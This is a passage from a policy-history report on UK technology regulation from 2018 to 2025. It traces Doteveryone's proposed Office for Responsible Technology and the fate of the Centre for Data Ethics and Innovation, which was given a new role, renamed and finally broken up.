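Denham made the fullest case against a second regulator. She told the Science and Technology Committee in January that the Centre should be "a deliberative body, not an adjudicative body", because nobody would want "two sets of permissions and oversight". She said that data protection law already applied to AI in every sector where it used personal data, that regulators such as the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom could deal with its uses in their own fields, and that a separate AI regulator would confuse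 matters. Denham also planned to bring the regulators together herself, a job that Doteveryone later wanted the Office to do.

She repeated the point in August in *The Information Commissioner's response* (2018), where she welcomed the government's statement that the Centre would not regulate. The ICO already had a legal duty to advise the government on data protection, and she wanted the Centre to consult her office while drafting its recommendations. She was also concerned that a power for the Centre to request information might conflict with the ICO's powers and affect its investigations. For example, a company under investigation could receive demands for the same records from ICO investigators considering a penalty and from Centre researchers who had promised confidentiality.

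Denham had an obvious interest in protecting the ICO's remit, but her objection is serious for parts of Doteveryone's plan. Lending specialists to regulators or reviewing their powers would not give companies a second set of permissions to obtain, but auditing companies, issuing warning notices and compelling disclosure might, unless Parliament clearly divided responsibilities between the Office and the ICO. Doteveryone did not say in its posts how they would be divided.

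Her evidence also supports Doteveryone's view that existing regulators were not enough by themselves. She told MPs that the ICO's remit would not cover every question society had about data. The ICO had never audited an algorithm and would need outside experts. Her August reply gave the example of anonymised data, the gap in the law that the academies' seminar had also identified. For questions like these she wanted the Centre to look ahead, promote ethical standards and lead public debate. She suggested it could work with the ICO and the advertising regulator on a citizens' jury, a panel of members of the public, to consider how political campaigns use data. Doteveryone wanted to consult the public too, but it also wanted a body that could make companies hand over the evidence.

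## What happened to the Centre and to Doteveryone's proposal after 2018?

The government never created the Office. It gave the Centre more staff and money but no statutory footing, changed its job in 2021, and broke it up in 2025.

### The Office, 2019 to 2020

On 31 January 2019 Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for the Centre, spoke at a Doteveryone conference in the British Library. According to the published text, *Jeremy Wright's speech at Doteveryone's Responsible Tech conference*, he said the Centre would identify "how and where we need to regulate" to make AI safe and ethical. He did not mention the Office. He named Doteveryone as one of the recipients of grants from a £1 million fund for digital leadership in charities, and promised a White Paper (a statement of planned legislation) on the responsibilities of online companies.

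In March 2019 the House of Lords Communications Committee, which had heard evidence from Coldicutt the year before, came closer to Doteveryone's view. Its report, *Regulating in a digital world*, described regulation as fragmented, with problems that fell outside every regulator's remit. The committee summarised the Office in one sentence and then recommended its own body, the Digital Authority. It did not say that it had taken the idea from Doteveryone. Denham had also suggested a body to scan the horizon and help coordinate regulators, and the committee discussed her suggestion first. Elsewhere, it listed Doteveryone among several groups whose work "reinforced our view that action is necessary".

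The two designs had much in common. A 2022 briefing by the House of Lords Library lists ten functions for the Digital Authority, including finding gaps in regulation, horizon scanning, lending expert investigators to regulators, surveying the public and raising awareness. Redress is not among the ten. The authority would have had more power over regulators than the Office would have had, because it could have instructed them to deal with particular problems. The committee also settled questions that Doteveryone had left open. Regulators' chief executives would sit on the board under an independent chair, and the authority would answer to a Cabinet Office minister and report to Parliament every quarter.

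The House of Lords Communications Committee wanted the Centre to remain an adviser and the ICO to set rules for algorithms and audit the riskiest uses. The ICO would also publish a code of best practice "informed by the work of" the Centre, and the code could become the basis for a quality mark. In the mortgage case, the Centre might work out how to test a lending algorithm for bias, and the ICO would put the test into its code and audit the lender.

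When the Lords debated the report on 12 June, Lord Gilbert, who had chaired the inquiry, called for "co-ordination, not proliferation, of regulators", according to Parallel Parliament's *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report)* (2019). Lord Ashton, replying for the government, said the Centre would partly cover the forward-looking work proposed for the Digital Authority. He worried that a completely new body would take too long to set up, and promised only that ministers would "consider it further" (Parallel Parliament, 2019). Doteveryone had hoped the Centre would become the foundation for a larger body, but Lord Ashton was using it as part of his answer to a call for one.

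By then ministers had published the Online Harms White Paper, which proposed an independent regulator to enforce a duty of care on online companies. Doteveryone welcomed the ambition but described the plans as a "hodge-podge" of codes and initiatives. It again called for an Office to sit above the regulators and "create coherence".

Doteveryone's plan had changed since October 2018, as its full response of 1 July, *The Online Harms White Paper* (2019), shows. The part on horizon scanning no longer suggested turning the Centre into the Office for Responsible Technology. It treated the Centre as one of several bodies that did horizon scanning, along with the Government Office for Science and a proposed Regulatory Horizons Council. The Office for Responsible Technology would bring these bodies together as a network and coordinate their work, and the network would publish regular bulletins so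 that companies could prepare.

Doteveryone also wanted the new online harms regulator to handle much of the redress. The regulator would audit companies' complaints handling and run a "societal harms unit" to look for damage that individuals cannot see. It could also order companies to correct harmful design features, such as a recommendation system that pushed harmful content at particular groups. This power resembled the stop notice in the 2018 green paper.

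In the same response, Doteveryone said it was pleased that its research had "contributed to the policy development" of the White Paper. This is Doteveryone's own assessment of its influence on online harms policy, not on the Centre.

Doteveryone made its last major call for the Office in May 2020, in a survey report on public attitudes. SCL's *Doteveryone report recommends creation of an Office for Responsible Technology* (2020) reports that 58% of people thought the technology sector was regulated too little, and over a quarter said they had reported a problem online and nothing had happened. Doteveryone wanted the Office to lead the reform of regulation after the pandemic. It proposed that the online harms regulator oversee complaints processes, and that consumer champions with digital expertise demand collective redress and take up unresolved disputes.

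Doteveryone closed later that year. The Ada Lovelace Institute keeps its research available to the public, and the Open Data Institute took over its tools for responsible innovation, according to Doteveryone. One of Doteveryone's last projects was a prototype for a shared online complaints platform, by Richard Pope, the technologist who had warned against a "regulator of everything".

### The Centre under Roger Taylor

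Five days after Wright's speech, Roger Taylor answered MPs' questions about the Centre's independence. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019), he said a statutory footing would not make "the blindest bit of difference" in practice, because the board would act independently without it. He still thought the law should secure that independence, and hoped ministers would address this early in 2020. Until then, he said, it depended on "the behaviour of the individuals" on the board.

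The MP Darren Jones asked what power Taylor would have if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate with a study. "None, apart from the power to say this is what has occurred", Taylor replied. Jones described an ethics review of a police force's predictive software, in which the suppliers had insisted on so many redactions that the reviewers could hardly draw conclusions. Taylor proposed working with regulators such as the ICO, which could demand information. That could work where a regulator had the right powers, but the Centre was also supposed to examine the gaps between regulators, where there might be no regulator with those powers.

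Taylor agreed that a power to request information would be the natural first addition, perhaps followed by a duty on regulators to respond to the Centre's recommendations. He wanted to test the voluntary model before asking for either. He also said the Centre would need a larger budget to do everything the public might reasonably expect of it.

Taylor's reasoning on the structure of regulation was close to Doteveryone's. He said nobody could give the part of a financial regulator's job that involved machines to somebody else, but there was a case for an organisation that looked across all the regulators and identified weaknesses. He believed the Centre could be that organisation. He mentioned Doteveryone once, together with Nesta, for its experience of engaging the public, and did not mention the Office.

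The Centre published its *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* in March 2019. It described itself as "led by an independent board of experts" and repeated the government's commitment to put it on a statutory footing. It also listed nine questions for choosing projects. One was how well a subject fitted the priorities of DCMS and the wider government, which is an odd test for an adviser that might need to study subjects that ministers would rather avoid. The other questions covered matters such as urgency and public concern, so a poor fit did not automatically rule a subject out.

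The Centre published its review of online targeting in February 2020, two months late, and its review of algorithmic bias that November, eight months late. In the first review, it concluded that large platforms were not accountable enough for the effects of the systems they used to recommend content and show advertisements. It wanted a regulator to oversee those systems, with powers to gather information and audit algorithms. It also wanted Ofcom to be able to secure researchers' access to platforms' data. Like Doteveryone, it thought a public body needed the power to compel information.

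For the bias review, the Centre studied policing, local government, financial services and recruitment. It argued that an organisation remains responsible for its decisions whether people or algorithms make them, so a lender could not blame its software for overcharging women. It also called for transparency when public bodies use algorithms in significant decisions about people.

This report's main source for the government's response is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's own *Two year review* (2021). In it, the Centre said the government's draft Online Safety Bill had adopted "the spirit" of its recommendations on overseeing targeting. The draft went less far on researchers' access, requiring Ofcom only to investigate how to improve it. After the Centre's bias review, the Central Digital and Data Office, a government unit, began working with the Centre on a transparency standard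 for algorithms in the public sector.

These are signs of influence, but the evidence is weaker for the bill than for the standard. Ministers had already proposed a regulator for online companies in 2019, before the Centre finished its review, and might have given it similar powers anyway. The Centre worked directly with the officials responsible for the standard.

Between 2018 and 2021 the Centre grew from 3 staff to 46. Its annual budget rose from £2.5 million in 2019–20 to £4.5 million in 2021–22, still about an eighth of Doteveryone's estimate for the Office. It also did more practical work for other public bodies, such as advising on the NHS contact-tracing app during the pandemic and helping the Ministry of Defence draft ethical principles for AI.

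### From adviser to directorate

Taylor left in July 2021. On 10 September, the UK government said in a written statement that the Centre's primary role would be "operationalising government's data and AI policy". John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, said an internal review had shown that organisations needed more active support to innovate responsibly. He considered the Centre's status as an expert committee adequate for the new role and did not plan to put it on a statutory footing "at this time". The Centre would also no longer report to Parliament separately from DCMS, which removed one of the two safeguards that ministers had offered in 2018.

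Ministers also appointed a new advisory board. The Centre said in *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021) that the board would give "hands-on support" to projects and help shape the work programme. In 2019 it had said that its board led the organisation.

Whittingdale's reasoning was consistent, since a team that carries out government policy needs independence less than an adviser that judges it. But his argument depends on accepting the Centre's new role of carrying out policy. Taylor had described an adviser able to tell ministers "things that you have done that you should not have done", and the case for protecting such an adviser in law was as strong in 2021 as in 2018.

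On 6 February 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. By then it was a directorate of the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government's announcement, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), said the new name more accurately reflected the unit's mission of developing tools to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. The name resembles that of Doteveryone's proposed Office, but the announcement does not connect the two, and helping organisations adopt AI is very different from checking how companies treat complaints.

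A month later an MP asked whether the unit would have an advisory board. Julia Lopez, a DSIT minister, replied that it was a directorate and could draw on a range of experts, including "former board members", according to Parallel Parliament's *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024).

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit lasted less than a year under its new name. In January 2025 DSIT divided its work among three teams, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). The Government Digital Service took over work on the public sector's use of AI and data, the AI Opportunities Unit took over AI assurance (services that test and audit AI systems), and the Digital Inclusion team took over research on public attitudes.

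Lane Fox was by then co-chair of the advisory board for the government's new digital centre, a role she discussed in *Ambitious and future-thinking* (Lane Fox, 2024). Ministers later confirmed that this centre would be called the Government Digital Service (UK Parliament, *Digital centre of government*). Lane Fox, who founded Doteveryone, was therefore advising the organisation that inherited part of the Centre's work, although neither source links her appointment to the Centre or the Office.

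Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, confirmed in October 2025 that the department had "disbanded" the unit as a distinct directorate. His answers were not entirely consistent. On 20 October, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), he listed the Government Digital Service among the teams that had taken over the unit's work. The next day, according to Parallel Parliament, he said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and the service's. DSIT's account in January supports his first answer. Either way, no separate successor to the Centre remained. The Centre never had a statutory footing, so ministers could change its role, rename it and break it up without an Act of Parliament.

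### Where the Office's functions went

Coordination between regulators was the part of Doteveryone's proposal that a new body most clearly took up. In July 2020 the Competition and Markets Authority, Ofcom and the ICO formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the Financial Conduct Authority became a full member in April 2021. According to the House of Lords Library, the members planned to share knowledge through expert networks, connect their horizon scanning and recruit specialists. In the mortgage case, the financial regulator could now draw on the ICO's knowledge of data and algorithms through the forum.

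Five months before the three regulators formed the forum, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had recommended that they coordinate. The Centre noted this sequence without claiming to have caused the forum's creation. Denham had already planned such coordination in 2018. Neither the Centre nor the Lords Library credits Doteveryone.

The forum is much smaller than Doteveryone had in mind, as only four of about 90 regulators are members. It is also voluntary and cannot direct its members. In December 2021 the Lords committee, by then called the Communications and Digital Committee, welcomed it as a "small step in the right direction" and proposed turning it into a statutory Digital Regulation Board, with an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between regulators. The government refused in March 2022. It argued that such a board might make it unclear who was accountable,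 and that ministers and Parliament should settle conflicts between regulators' remits. Lord Ashton had given much the same reason in 2018 for making the Centre advisory.

The evidence work proposed for the Office was split among several bodies. The Centre studied public attitudes until DSIT moved that team in 2025, and the draft Online Safety Bill gave Ofcom a role in improving researchers' access to platforms' data. Neither arrangement included the general power to compel information that Doteveryone wanted.

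Neither the Centre nor the forum provided the general route to redress that Doteveryone had proposed. The forum's six objectives cover cooperation, regulatory policy, capabilities, future developments, innovation and international work, but not individual complaints. The borrower in the mortgage case could still go to the financial ombudsman, but neither body handled complaints that fell outside every ombudsman's remit.
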